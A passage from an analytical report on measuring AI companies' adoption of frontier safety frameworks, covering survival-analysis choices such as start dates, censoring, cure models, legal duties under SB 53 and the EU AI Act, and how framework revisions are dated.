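Companies chose whether to sign the Seoul commitments, and those that signed were probably readier to publish a framework than those that did not. All twelve companies on METR's list are signatories. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, the only companies in the index that did not sign, have no framework. This pattern would appear if signing led companies to publish, but also if companies signed because they already had a framework or were planning one.

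Companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House give some idea of how strong this selection might be. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang, Huang and colleagues doubt that the first group's extra time explains the gap. They suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

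Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. This largely repeats the previous finding, because the July signatories were the Forum's six members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group. It is only one company, and it was depleted by the time of scoring, but its score does not suggest that signing early makes a company behave better.

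All seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 later signed the Seoul commitments, and six are on METR's list. Of the eight that signed in September, three signed at Seoul (Cohere, IBM and Nvidia) and two are on the list. Whatever made a company willing to sign in July 2023 probably also made it more likely to publish a safety framework. If a model compared Seoul signatories with other companies, its estimate of the effect of signing at Seoul would therefore include the effect of that willingness.

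Studying only signatories avoids the comparison with non-signatories, but the results then describe only companies that were willing to make a public promise, and may not apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Some of the four companies that MLex reported as joining days before the Paris summit may have signed because their policies were ready or nearly ready. Magic had already published its policy, and Nvidia had published by March 2025. If they did sign for that reason, the decision to publish determined whether they entered the study population. This is less of a concern for the original sixteen, although three of them had also published before they signed.

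### Selection into an index

The Future of Life Institute chooses companies for the capability of their models and their continued investment in frontier systems. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. For the Summer 2026 edition, it consulted the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, on 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. DeepSeek released its V4 model after the cut-off.

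This is a sensible way to choose companies for an index of current leaders, but it can distort adoption data. If the institute had dropped DeepSeek, the share with frameworks would have risen from 5 of 9 to 5 of 8 (63%) without any company publishing a new framework. Mistral is the only European company in the index and may have been included because of the regional rule. Dropping Mistral as well would have raised the share to 5 of 7 (71%).

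A list of leading companies in 2026 is also a poor guide to which companies were at risk of adopting a framework in 2023. It includes companies because they later succeeded and omits those that fell behind, such as Inflection. The direction of the bias is unclear. Using the list would overstate adoption if companies with good safety teams are also better at staying competitive, but understate it if safety work slows companies down.

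The better approach is to build the list forward in time. A company enters in the first quarter when one of its models ranks in the top ten on an archived leaderboard, and it stays in the data even if its models later fall behind. The institute thanks Arena for historical rankings, so the records needed exist for at least part of the period.

### Four places to start the clock

The clock could start with the first framework in September 2023, a company's founding, its first frontier model or its signature. The table applies each starting point to OpenAI, an early adopter (December 2023), and xAI, a late one (August 2025). Both adoption dates follow the dating rule proposed earlier.

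OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and its first frontier model is taken to be GPT-4, released in March 2023. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released its first Grok model that November.

| Clock starts with | OpenAI's waiting time | xAI's waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| The first framework, September 2023 | 3 months | 23 months |
| The company's founding | 96 months | 29 months |
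| Its first frontier model | 9 months | 21 months |
| Its Seoul signature, May 2024 | −5 months | 15 months |

Starting the clock at a company's founding makes OpenAI look more than three times as slow as xAI to adopt a safety framework. This starting point is even less suitable for older companies. Microsoft, founded in 1975, would be recorded as taking almost 50 years, nearly all of it before anyone had proposed such a framework.

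Starting the clock at a company's first frontier model is better justified, since that is when the company begins to pose the relevant risks. But coders will disagree about which model that was. Choosing GPT-3, from 2020, would raise OpenAI's waiting time to about three and a half years, and choosing Grok 3, from February 2025, would cut xAI's to six months. A company can also publish a framework before it has a frontier model, as Nvidia did, in which case it would have adopted before its clock started.

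A study of whether companies kept their promise should start each company's clock on the date it signed. The original signatories had 265 days between the Seoul announcement on 21 May 2024 and the Paris deadline on 10 February 2025, while the four later signatories had three. Starting every clock at the Seoul announcement would count 1,060 company-days of notice for those four instead of 12. OpenAI published before signing, so its waiting time is negative, and ordinary event-history software will reject or drop it.

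September 2023 is the best start for explaining who adopts early, late or never, but Anthropic's own adoption sets that date. Anthropic's waiting time is therefore zero when measured in days from 19 September, and some programs discard companies with a waiting time of zero. Dividing time into calendar quarters avoids the zero. The clock then starts on 1 July 2023, and Anthropic contributes one row, for the quarter in which it adopted.

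Medical researchers face the same choice, and it can determine the result. Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues (2026), in *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications*, studied 29,607 older patients with fractures in German hospitals that earned a quality certificate. When time was measured from each patient's admission, the hazard of death after certification was 1.04 times the hazard before it, which was not a statistically significant difference. In calendar time, the ratio was 1.13 and significant, so certification appeared to harm patients.

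The apparent harm came from the choice of clock. The risk of dying was highest just after admission and then fell. On any given date, the patients admitted before certification had usually been in the study longer and had passed the period of highest risk, so the newer patients looked worse off. When Vilsmeier and colleagues included both time scales in one model, the ratio was 1.00.

In that study, the risk depended mainly on time since admission. For safety frameworks, calendar time probably matters more, because the Paris summit and the European rules came on the same dates for all companies. A survival model compares each adopter with the companies still at risk at the same point on the clock. On a calendar clock, it compares xAI in August 2025 with other companies that had no framework that month. On a clock that starts at founding, it compares xAI with OpenAI in May 2018, more than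 five years before the first framework existed. Calendar time should be the main scale, and company age can be a column if the researcher thinks it matters.

### Companies that published before Seoul

Anthropic published its framework 245 days before the Seoul commitments were announced, OpenAI 155 days before and Google DeepMind four days before. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the commitments as inspired by these three frameworks. A study that treats all ten adoptions among the original signatories as responses to Seoul therefore reverses the direction of influence for three of them.

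A dataset that starts at Seoul is left-truncated and misses these three adoptions. A researcher who wants to know how companies responded to the promise should leave out those three companies and report that 7 of the other 13 (54%) adopted a framework. Recording the three as adopting on day zero would give a hazard of 3/16 for the day of the announcement, making the promise seem to have worked instantly. A researcher who wants to explain why Anthropic went first needs data that begin in 2023.

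Starting earlier creates the opposite danger of counting time when a company could not have adopted a framework. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls the result "immortality bias". In a medical study, patients who join late must have survived until then, so counting their earlier years as time at risk makes survival look better than it was. Counting the months before a start-up existed similarly makes adoption look slower than it was.

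Suppose a researcher adds four start-ups, founded in October 2024, to the sixteen original signatories, and none of the four publishes a framework by December 2025. The start-ups are invented, but the other figures come from METR's list.

| Treatment of the start-ups | Hazard to September 2024 | Hazard from October 2024 to December 2025 | Share without a framework at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk from their founding | 4/16 = 0.25 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 0.47 |
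| At risk from September 2023 | 4/20 = 0.20 | 6/16 = 0.375 | 0.50 |

The mistake makes the hazard appear to rise by 88% when it rose by 50%, so someone looking for an effect of the Paris deadline would find a bigger one than the data support.

The remedy is to add each company to the risk set only once it is under observation and could adopt a framework. *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* tested this adjustment on simulated patients. Ignoring delayed entry severely biased the estimates, and adjusting the risk set removed the bias. The adjustment requires the timing of entry to be unrelated to the event after accounting for the patients' characteristics. The late Seoul signatories may violate this condition if they signed because they were about to publish a framework.

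Following the sixteen original signatories from 2023 onward still has a smaller version of the same problem, because nobody knew in 2023 which companies would sign. The early risk set leaves out developers that neither published nor signed, so the estimated hazard before Seoul is somewhat too high. Adding Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek lowers it from 3/16 (0.19) to 3/18 (0.17).

### Entry, exit and changes of name

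Companies also merge, lose their staff and change their names, so coders need a rule for deciding when a company still counts as the same one. Competition law offers a workable rule. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's team, which Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* defines an enterprise by its business activities, which need not match a legal entity. The test is whether the people, know-how and other assets that changed hands allow those activities to continue under a new owner.

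By that test, the CMA found that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models. Yet Inflection signed the Seoul commitments 63 days after the announcement, and METR still listed it in December 2025 as a signatory without a framework. A study of frontier developers should remove Inflection from the risk set on 19 March 2024 and record its exit as a competing event. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024), but that date is too late because the team had already moved. Microsoft's later framework should not count as Inflection's.

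A study of broken promises should keep Inflection, because the company made its promise after losing its team. Without Inflection, the share of original signatories with a framework rises from 10 of 16 (63%) to 10 of 15 (67%).

The same decision shows that companies may not be independent of each other. The CMA counted OpenAI's products among Microsoft's activities, on the grounds that Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it the ability to influence OpenAI's policy. The two companies published separate frameworks more than a year apart, so they should remain separate units. But a diffusion study needs a column for ownership links, or researchers may mistake an investor's influence for imitation between rivals.

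AGORA's copy of the Seoul text lists "Google", while METR lists the framework under "Google DeepMind". Software that matches companies by name would code Google as a signatory with no framework and Google DeepMind as an adopter that never signed. The share of original signatories with a framework would then fall to 9 of 16 (56%). The names Zhipu.ai and Z.ai could cause the same problem. Each company should have a permanent identifier, with its names and their dates in a separate table.

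xAI will need several rows in that table. Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that SpaceX had acquired the company, as reported in Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). The new name, SpaceXAI, became official that July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. The developer of Grok continued under a new owner, so it keeps its identifier. SpaceX does not become a new company at risk, and SpaceXAI does not become a new adopter.

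The merger came after xAI first adopted a framework, so it cannot affect the company's waiting time. An earlier deal, however, could help explain that waiting time. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI bought the social network X in March 2025 for $33 billion in stock. The purchase fell between xAI's February draft and its August framework, so if August is the adoption date, the company grew abruptly while it was still at risk. The dataset therefore needs a separate figure for xAI's size in each quarter.

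A start-up founded after 2023 enters the Seoul population only if it signs the Seoul commitments, and enters a frontier population when it first reaches the top ten. If it has already published a framework by then, it never joins the frontier risk set, but it should stay in the file with its publication date so that counts of rivals' frameworks include its own.

### A main population and a check

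The original sixteen signatories are the best main population, observed in calendar quarters from July 2023. An official list defines the group, which includes both the first adopters and companies that never published a framework. But all sixteen signed on the same day, so a researcher cannot separate the effect of signing from the effect of anything else that happened in May 2024. For the narrower question of how companies responded to the deadline, the best population is the thirteen signatories that had no framework when they signed.

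The check should use a population of frontier companies built forwards from archived leaderboards. Until someone compiles one, the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are a rough substitute. Seven of them are also original signatories, so switching from the main population to the index removes the other nine signatories, five of which have frameworks, and adds Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which do not. If a result changes, the researcher can add and remove these companies one at a time to see which ones caused the change.

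## Handling companies with no framework, uncertain dates and legal duties

Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories have no framework on METR's list, so they have no adoption date to enter. For several other companies, the evidence gives only a range of dates. Since January 2026, a company that publishes a framework may be doing so only because the law requires it. Event-history analysis can handle all three problems, but its methods for doing so rest on assumptions that framework data can easily violate.

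### When each company was last seen without a framework

A company without a framework still needs a date, which is the last day someone looked for one and found none. Among the eight signatories without a framework, that date varies by about six months.

| Signatory | Last seen without a framework | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Z.ai | 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Samsung | June 2026 | Its website, which still carried only the on-device framework |
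| IBM, Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI, MiniMax | December 2025 | METR |

Extending all eight companies' records to the present would treat the lack of a well-known announcement as an observation that they still have no framework. For example, Mistral launched its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and described red-teaming it with cybersecurity leaders and state authorities before releasing the weights. Red-teaming is a safety practice, but it does not show whether Mistral has a framework, so its last date should stay at 3 June until someone checks its website again.

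Wang and colleagues cite an Inflection document called "Our policy on frontier safety", which METR does not count. A coder should check whether it meets the content rule before recording that Inflection never published a framework. Until then, Inflection counts as a non-publisher here.

### What right censoring assumes

Companies with no framework are right-censored. We know that each went without one through its last observed period, but not for how much longer. In the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under a given model), a company that adopts in period t contributes the probability of adopting then, h(t) × S(t − 1). A company last seen without a framework in period c contributes S(c), the probability of not adopting through period c, without being treated as having refused to adopt.

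The method assumes that censoring carries no information about the hazard. Among companies with the same recorded characteristics, those that drop out of view must be as likely to adopt afterwards as those that remain. The assumption is safe when observation stops for reasons unrelated to the companies' plans. For example, the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 because it had an index to publish, which was unrelated to Mistral's plans.

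The assumption fails if companies disappear because they have fallen behind or given up on safety work. The estimated share of adopters is then too high, as with the invented Company D.

### The thirteen signatories that had no framework at Seoul

The Kaplan–Meier estimate applies the survival calculation from the first section at each date on which a company adopts a framework. If d companies adopt on a date when n are still at risk, the estimate is multiplied by 1 − d/n. It does not change between adoption dates.

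The table follows the thirteen original signatories that had no framework on 21 May 2024. Only documents on METR's list count as frameworks. The dates for Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon are the best available but still need confirming. The table has two versions, one dating xAI's adoption from its draft of February 2025 and the other from its final text that August.

| Date | What happened | At risk (draft counts) | S(t) (draft counts) | At risk (final text only) | S(t) (final text only) |
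|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2024 | Naver published | 13 | 0.92 | 13 | 0.92 |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta published | 12 | 0.85 | 12 | 0.85 |
| 6 February 2025 | G42 published | 11 | 0.77 | 11 | 0.77 |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft published | 10 | 0.69 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 9 February 2025 | Amazon published | 9 | 0.62 | 9 | 0.62 |
| 10 February 2025 | xAI published its draft | 8 | 0.54 | 8 | 0.62 |
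| 11 February 2025 | Cohere published | 7 | 0.46 | 8 | 0.54 |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI published its final text | 6 | 0.46 | 7 | 0.46 |
| December 2025 | IBM, Inflection and Technology Innovation Institute last seen | 6 | 0.46 | 6 | 0.46 |
| June 2026 | Mistral, Samsung and Z.ai last seen | 3 | 0.46 | 3 | 0.46 |
| End of 2026 | Nobody under observation | 0 | No estimate | 0 | No estimate |

By the close of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, seven of the thirteen companies (54%) had published a framework if xAI's draft counts, and six (46%) if it does not. By the stricter deadline of 10 February, the figures were six (46%) and five (38%), because Cohere counts only by the later date.

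The two curves differ for only about six months, but the median waiting time falls in that period. Half of the companies had published within 266 days if the draft counts, and within 456 days if it does not. A researcher who excluded the draft and reported only the median would make the signatories look much slower because of one decision about one company.

Both curves can be drawn to the end of 2026 as a flat line at 0.46, but from June onwards this assumes that none of the six remaining companies has published since it was last observed. If all six had, the true figure would be 0. A chart should use a dashed line for those months. Even before June the estimate is imprecise. Treating the thirteen companies as a sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.19 to 0.73.

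The estimate also depends on which companies were still being tracked. If Mistral had published in May 2026, when the data covered only Mistral, Samsung and Z.ai, the curve would have dropped to 0.46 × 2/3, or 0.31. If someone had also kept checking IBM, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute and found nothing, it would have dropped only to 0.46 × 5/6, or 0.38. The lower figure assumes that the three untracked companies were publishing at the same rate as the three tracked ones, which is unlikely for Inflection because it had lost almost its whole team. Rechecking five or six websites takes an afternoon and is better than a statistical correction.

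### Companies that may never adopt

Some of the six may never publish. A split-population model gives that possibility its own parameter. Medical statisticians call it a cure model, because some patients are cured and never relapse. Let π be the share of companies that will never adopt, and let S_u(t) be the survival function for those that eventually will. Then

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

Here S(t) levels off at π, whereas in an ordinary model it usually falls towards 0 over time. This suits the subject because some companies, such as those that have left frontier development, will never publish a framework. The model also lets a researcher study separately what makes a company willing to publish at all and what makes a willing company publish sooner.

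Unfortunately, thirteen companies can hardly identify π. The curve has been level at 0.46 since August 2025 at the latest, which could mean that 46% will never adopt. But it could also mean that some will adopt and have not got round to it. All of these combinations give exactly 0.46:

| Share that will never adopt (π) | Share of eventual adopters that have not yet published |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
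| 0.20 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 10% |
| 0.46 | 0% |

To choose between them, the researcher has to assume a shape for S_u(t). The simplest choice is a constant hazard among eventual adopters. If xAI's draft is counted and the dates of last observation are 1 December 2025 and 3 June 2026, the best-fitting value of π is about 0.35 (95% interval 0 to about 0.69). The log-likelihood is −53.3 at the best fit and −53.7 with no never-adopters (π = 0). This gap of about 0.4 is smaller than the gap of about 1.9 required to reject the simpler model under the usual test.

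Even that wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a constant hazard. That assumption is plainly wrong, since six of the seven adoptions happened within nine days. A model with a spike at the deadline and a low hazard afterwards would give a different π, and the data so far cannot show which value is right. Adding columns for home country or size adds to the uncertainty, because the model must then estimate two effects for each column from seven adoptions.

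Treating "never" as a fixed property of a company is also a conceptual problem, because a company that would never have published a framework voluntarily may do so once a law requires it. A better measure is the share of companies without a framework at the last date of observation. Companies that have left frontier development can be recorded as having had a competing event, as proposed earlier for Inflection.

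### When only a range of dates is known

Most of the dates in the table come from file names, announcements and archived lists. Without those sources, the only evidence would be two METR reports. The first, from 29 August 2024, compares three frameworks, and the update, from 26 March 2025, lists twelve. Seven of the thirteen signatories appear only in the update, so their adoption would seem to be interval-censored between the two dates, which are 100 and 309 days after Seoul.

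A common shortcut is to use the midpoint, which dates all seven adoptions to 11 December 2024. That is about two months too early for six of the companies and almost six months too late for Naver. All seven would appear to have adopted well before the Paris deadline, and a test for a rush of adoptions in February 2025 would find none.

The alternative is to use the whole interval. If L is the last date without a framework and R is the first date with one, the company contributes

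P(L < T ≤ R) = S(L) − S(R)

which is the probability of adopting at some point in between. The six companies that had still not published contribute S(309). With a constant hazard λ, S(t) = e^(−λt), and the likelihood for all thirteen is

[S(100) − S(309)]^7 × S(309)^6

This is largest when λ is about 6.6% a month. Midpoint dating gives 6.5%, and the actual dates, with follow-up ending on the same day in March, give 6.2%.

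Midpoint dating therefore does little harm to the estimated average rate, but it distorts timing by imposing a precise pattern that the data don't support. With only these two reports, a low background hazard that rises sharply at the Paris deadline fits as well as a steady hazard, provided both imply the same number of adoptions between the reports. The interval likelihood correctly allows for both possibilities. A researcher interested in the deadline would need more precise adoption dates.

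The interval can also be wrong. Naver published on 17 June 2024, ten weeks before METR's first report, so its true date lies outside the supposed interval. METR had set out to compare three policies and never said that the other signatories had none. Its November 2024 update still covered only those three, although Naver and Magic had both published by then. A left end is valid only if the organization behind the source looked for the company's framework and reported that there was none.

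If the August report is not evidence that the seven companies lacked frameworks, the left end of the range moves back to the Seoul announcement and each company contributes 1 − S(309) to the likelihood. The estimated hazard then rises from 6.6% to 7.6% a month. This changes the estimate much more than switching from midpoints to intervals does, so the evidence for each end of the range deserves more attention than the choice of method. In the real dataset, the midpoint is acceptable when the whole range falls within one calendar quarter and contains no deadline or legal date.

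### What the laws require and when

Until the end of 2025, companies that published frameworks were making voluntary commitments. Three sets of rules matter for coding the period after that.

| Rules | Relevant duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code of practice | Adopt a framework and send it to the AI Office | Applies from 2 August 2025, enforced for new models from 2 August 2026 |
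| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Have a framework that describes thresholds for catastrophic risk | Registration due by 1 January 2027 |

California's law affects how companies word their frameworks as well as how many companies publish them. Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that large developers must follow the practices in their published frameworks and may face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A sentence that would have been a public pledge in 2024 can now create legal liability, so a company has a reason to word it more cautiously. A dataset that records only the act of publishing will miss these differences in motives and consequences.

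The European duty centres on confirming a framework and giving the regulator access to it, rather than on publishing it. Under the code of practice, a company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the company must then give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, full access to the framework within five business days. Companies must publish only high-level summaries, and only when these are needed to reduce risks.

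This difference helps classify xAI's final text of 20 August 2025. European law may have prompted it, but none of the three sets of rules required xAI to publish the full document on its website at that time. For a study of publication, xAI's adoption was therefore voluntary. Publication became compulsory on 1 January 2026, and only for companies that California's law covers.

That group can change because the state's technology department must review the definitions each year and may recommend updates, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The dataset needs a legal-duty column with a value for each company in each quarter. The column should allow "unknown" for companies that do not disclose their computing power.

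### Documents written for a statute

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a separate document written for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major company to set out its plans for complying. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the new document is for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains the company's voluntary policy and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

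OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and described the older Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The new document is OpenAI's full statutory framework in California, but in Europe it is only the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework that outsiders cannot read.

The statutory documents also define danger differently. OpenAI's covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, close to California's wording. Its Preparedness Framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's compliance framework, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar distinction, saying that the Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for events at the most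 extreme end, such as existential threats.

Neither document is a first adoption, since both companies had published frameworks in 2023. A coder could still record them as first adoptions by using the document that a regulator or law firm would now call the company's "frontier AI framework". That would make the two earliest adopters the two latest, moving Anthropic's adoption 27 months, from September 2023 to December 2025, and OpenAI's from December 2023 to May 2026.

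The content rule proposed earlier does not prevent this mistake. OpenAI's new document sets tiers of dangerous capability and rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it enough. This ties a threshold to a halt, so the document qualifies on its content. It differs from the Preparedness Framework in purpose, which needs its own column. The values could be "voluntary", "statutory" and "both", supported by the sentence in which the company names the law.

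The dates of these documents are also poor evidence of whether a company complied. OpenAI released its new framework 147 days after the Californian duty began, but this alone does not show it was late, because its earlier published framework might have met the requirement in the meantime.

### Three ways to model the change

The difficult case is a company that publishes its first framework because a law requires it. None of the thirteen signatories is known to have done this yet, so the example below uses an invented continuation of their data to show how the case would be coded under each of the three main approaches.

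By the end of 2025, seven of the thirteen companies had published frameworks. Suppose that in 2026 three of the remaining six come under a legal duty and publish statutory frameworks. One of the other three then publishes voluntarily, and two never publish.

**Censoring at the legal date** removes the three companies from the risk set when their duty begins. The voluntary survival function falls from 0.46 to 0.46 × 2/3, or 0.31, so an estimated 69% of companies would have adopted voluntarily if there had been no law. This estimate is right only if the three companies under a duty would otherwise have been as likely to volunteer as the three that were not. California's law applies to companies with high revenue and very large training runs, and those characteristics probably also affect willingness to publish. The model would have to include them, and it probably can't with so few companies.

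Every company stays in the risk set if the legal duty is coded as a time-varying indicator, which is 0 until a company comes under the duty and 1 afterwards. All four new publications then count as adoptions, and S(t), the estimated share of companies that have not yet adopted, falls to 2/13, or 0.15. The indicator's coefficient estimates how much the duty changes the hazard, so this approach suits a study of the law's effect, but it treats a pledge and a compliance document as the same event.

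It also fails on the real data, because no first adoption has been observed among the six companies since the Californian duty began. If the duty covers any of them, the best-fitting coefficient is minus infinity, which would mean that a law requiring publication makes publication impossible. If it covers none of them, the column is always 0 for them and the effect cannot be estimated. Switching the column to 1 for every company in January 2026 would avoid the second problem, but the coefficient would then combine the law's effect with the effects of everything else that happened that year.

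The third approach treats voluntary and mandated publication as competing events. Each has its own hazard, h_v(t) and h_m(t), and a company remains in the risk set only while neither has happened:

S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h_v(t) − h_m(t))

The share that has published voluntarily by time t, called the cumulative incidence, is the sum over all periods s up to t:

F_v(t) = Σ S(s − 1) × h_v(s)

In the example, 8 of the 13 companies publish voluntarily (62%), 3 publish because they must (23%) and 2 do not publish (15%). Censoring the mandated cases gives an estimate of 69%. Reporting that figure as the share that actually volunteered would overstate it by about eight percentage points.

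Once mandated first adoptions exist, the best default is to treat voluntary and mandated adoption as competing events, because this separates them without guessing what would have happened under different laws. The drawback is that someone has to label each event, which is easy when a document cites a statute but harder when a company publishes shortly before a legal duty begins and doesn't mention it.

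For now, it is sensible to end the main analysis on 31 December 2025. None of these laws required publication before that date, so the three approaches give the same result. Companies could already anticipate the duty, however, because the governor had signed SB 53 on 29 September. Ending the analysis on the signing date is therefore a useful check, though it changes nothing for the thirteen signatories, whose last adoption was in August. If xAI's final text is its adoption event, ending the analysis on 2 August 2025, when the European rules began to apply, makes the curve stop at 0.54 instead of 0.46.

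### Frameworks that outsiders cannot see

The European rules also allow a company to write a framework, confirm it and send it to the AI Office without publishing anything, and no tracker would record that event. According to the code's text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Office will treat what it receives under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

Two of the six original signatories without a framework, Mistral and IBM, may be in this position. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists both as signatories of the code, although a coder should confirm this against the Commission's list. Signing does not prove that a company has a framework, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who drafted the chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

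Mistral may well have a duty to give regulators a framework without having a duty to publish it. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold is ten times as high. Mistral Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters at a time, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. On that estimate, the model would pass the European threshold with about 34 trillion tokens and California's with about 340 trillion.

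How to code a confidential framework depends on how the study defines adoption. If the event is public release, as recommended earlier, a confidential framework doesn't count. Mistral and IBM then stay in the risk set, and the estimate for the thirteen signatories in June 2026 remains 0.46. If the event is having a framework at all, the two companies' status is unknown from 2 August 2025 onwards. Counting both as adopters lowers the estimate to 4/13, or 0.31, so the result is a range from 0.31 to 0.46.

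For that broader study, it is better to record "signed the code" and "framework known to exist" in separate columns and ask the two companies directly. If a company confirms that it has sent a framework to the AI Office, it can be entered as interval-censored, between the last date it is known to have had none and the date of its reply. Censoring both companies in August 2025 would be wrong because the method would treat their hazard as the same as everyone else's, when the rules that hid their adoption from view may also have led them to adopt.

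## Coding revisions, replacements and weakened commitments

By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework. The February 2026 version made the central promise of the first version depend partly on what rivals do. A dataset with one adoption date per company records none of these changes. In it, Anthropic adopts on 19 September 2023 and leaves the risk set, just as Cohere does on 11 February 2025. Such a dataset is enough for explaining who published first, but a researcher who wants to know whether frameworks last or get stronger also needs the later versions.

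### Four version histories

Anthropic appends a changelog to its policy, and Google DeepMind lists its versions with dates on its website. Meta's record is less complete. The date of its first version comes from METR's list, and the date of version 1.1 comes from the Future of Life Institute.

| Framework | Versions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April 2026), 3.2 (29 April 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
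| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Meta's Frontier AI Framework, now the Advanced AI Scaling Framework | First version (3 February 2025), 1.1 (14 July 2025), 2 (8 April 2026) |

The four companies have made 14 revisions between them, eight of them by Anthropic.

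A replacement should count as a revision when the company presents it as the successor to the old document. Meta changed its framework's title, but it calls the new document the "second iteration" of its framework and gives the old title. A coder who matches documents by name would mistakenly record a withdrawal and a new adoption in April 2026.

OpenAI's revision history is short, but its practices have changed more than its document has. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still "working on a framework" for its new training practices. Neither announcement counts as a revision, just as OpenAI's promise of October 2023 did not count as an adoption. The compliance document of May 2026 is not a revision either, because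 OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework in force alongside it.

### Why "last updated" is not an adoption date

Policy pages often display the date of the latest change more prominently than the date of the first version. A copy of Anthropic's policy page from before version 3.4 has "Last updated May 26, 2026" near the top. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the post announcing version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, now has two dates, 22 September 2025 and "Updated April 17, 2026". Both dates are more than a year after Google DeepMind first adopted a framework.

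The table shows the error from using the latest date for five companies. METR's December 2025 list gave no update for Cohere.

| Company | First version | Latest date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 26 May 2026 | 32 months |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 17 April 2026 | 23 months |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | 16 months |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 8 April 2026 | 14 months |
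| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 11 February 2025 | 0 |

Anthropic's error grew to almost 34 months with version 3.4, and it will grow again with the next one.

These errors are not random noise. Each equals the time between a company's first and latest versions, so it is largest for companies that started early and kept revising. Anthropic moves from first of the five to last, and Cohere from last to first. Spearman's rank correlation between the true order and the apparent one is

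ρ = 1 − 6 × 34 / (5 × 24) = −0.7

If a model is fitted to the wrong dates, the factors that make a company attentive to its framework would tend to look like causes of slow adoption.

Dating adoption by the latest version distorts the results more if the study ends in December 2025, the end date recommended earlier. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all issued versions of their frameworks in 2026, so they would be coded as not having adopted by the end of the study. The share of original Seoul signatories with a framework on METR's list would fall from 10 of 16 (63%) to at most 6 of 16 (38%).

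A coder can make this mistake even when a source has no "last updated" field. METR's comparison of twelve policies identifies Anthropic's as version 2.2, and a coder who used that version's date would put Anthropic's adoption in May 2025, 20 months late.

Automated monitoring can log an update when the framework itself has not changed. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) logged an update to Meta's framework on 22 July 2026 because a "Recent News" link on the page had changed from a story about a data centre to one about parental controls. ConductAtlas correctly labelled the change as editorial, but a script that collected only the dates would miss the label.

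The best way to keep new versions from overwriting the adoption date is to record each version as its own row in a separate table. The adoption date is then the date of the earliest qualifying row.

### Whether revisions have weakened commitments

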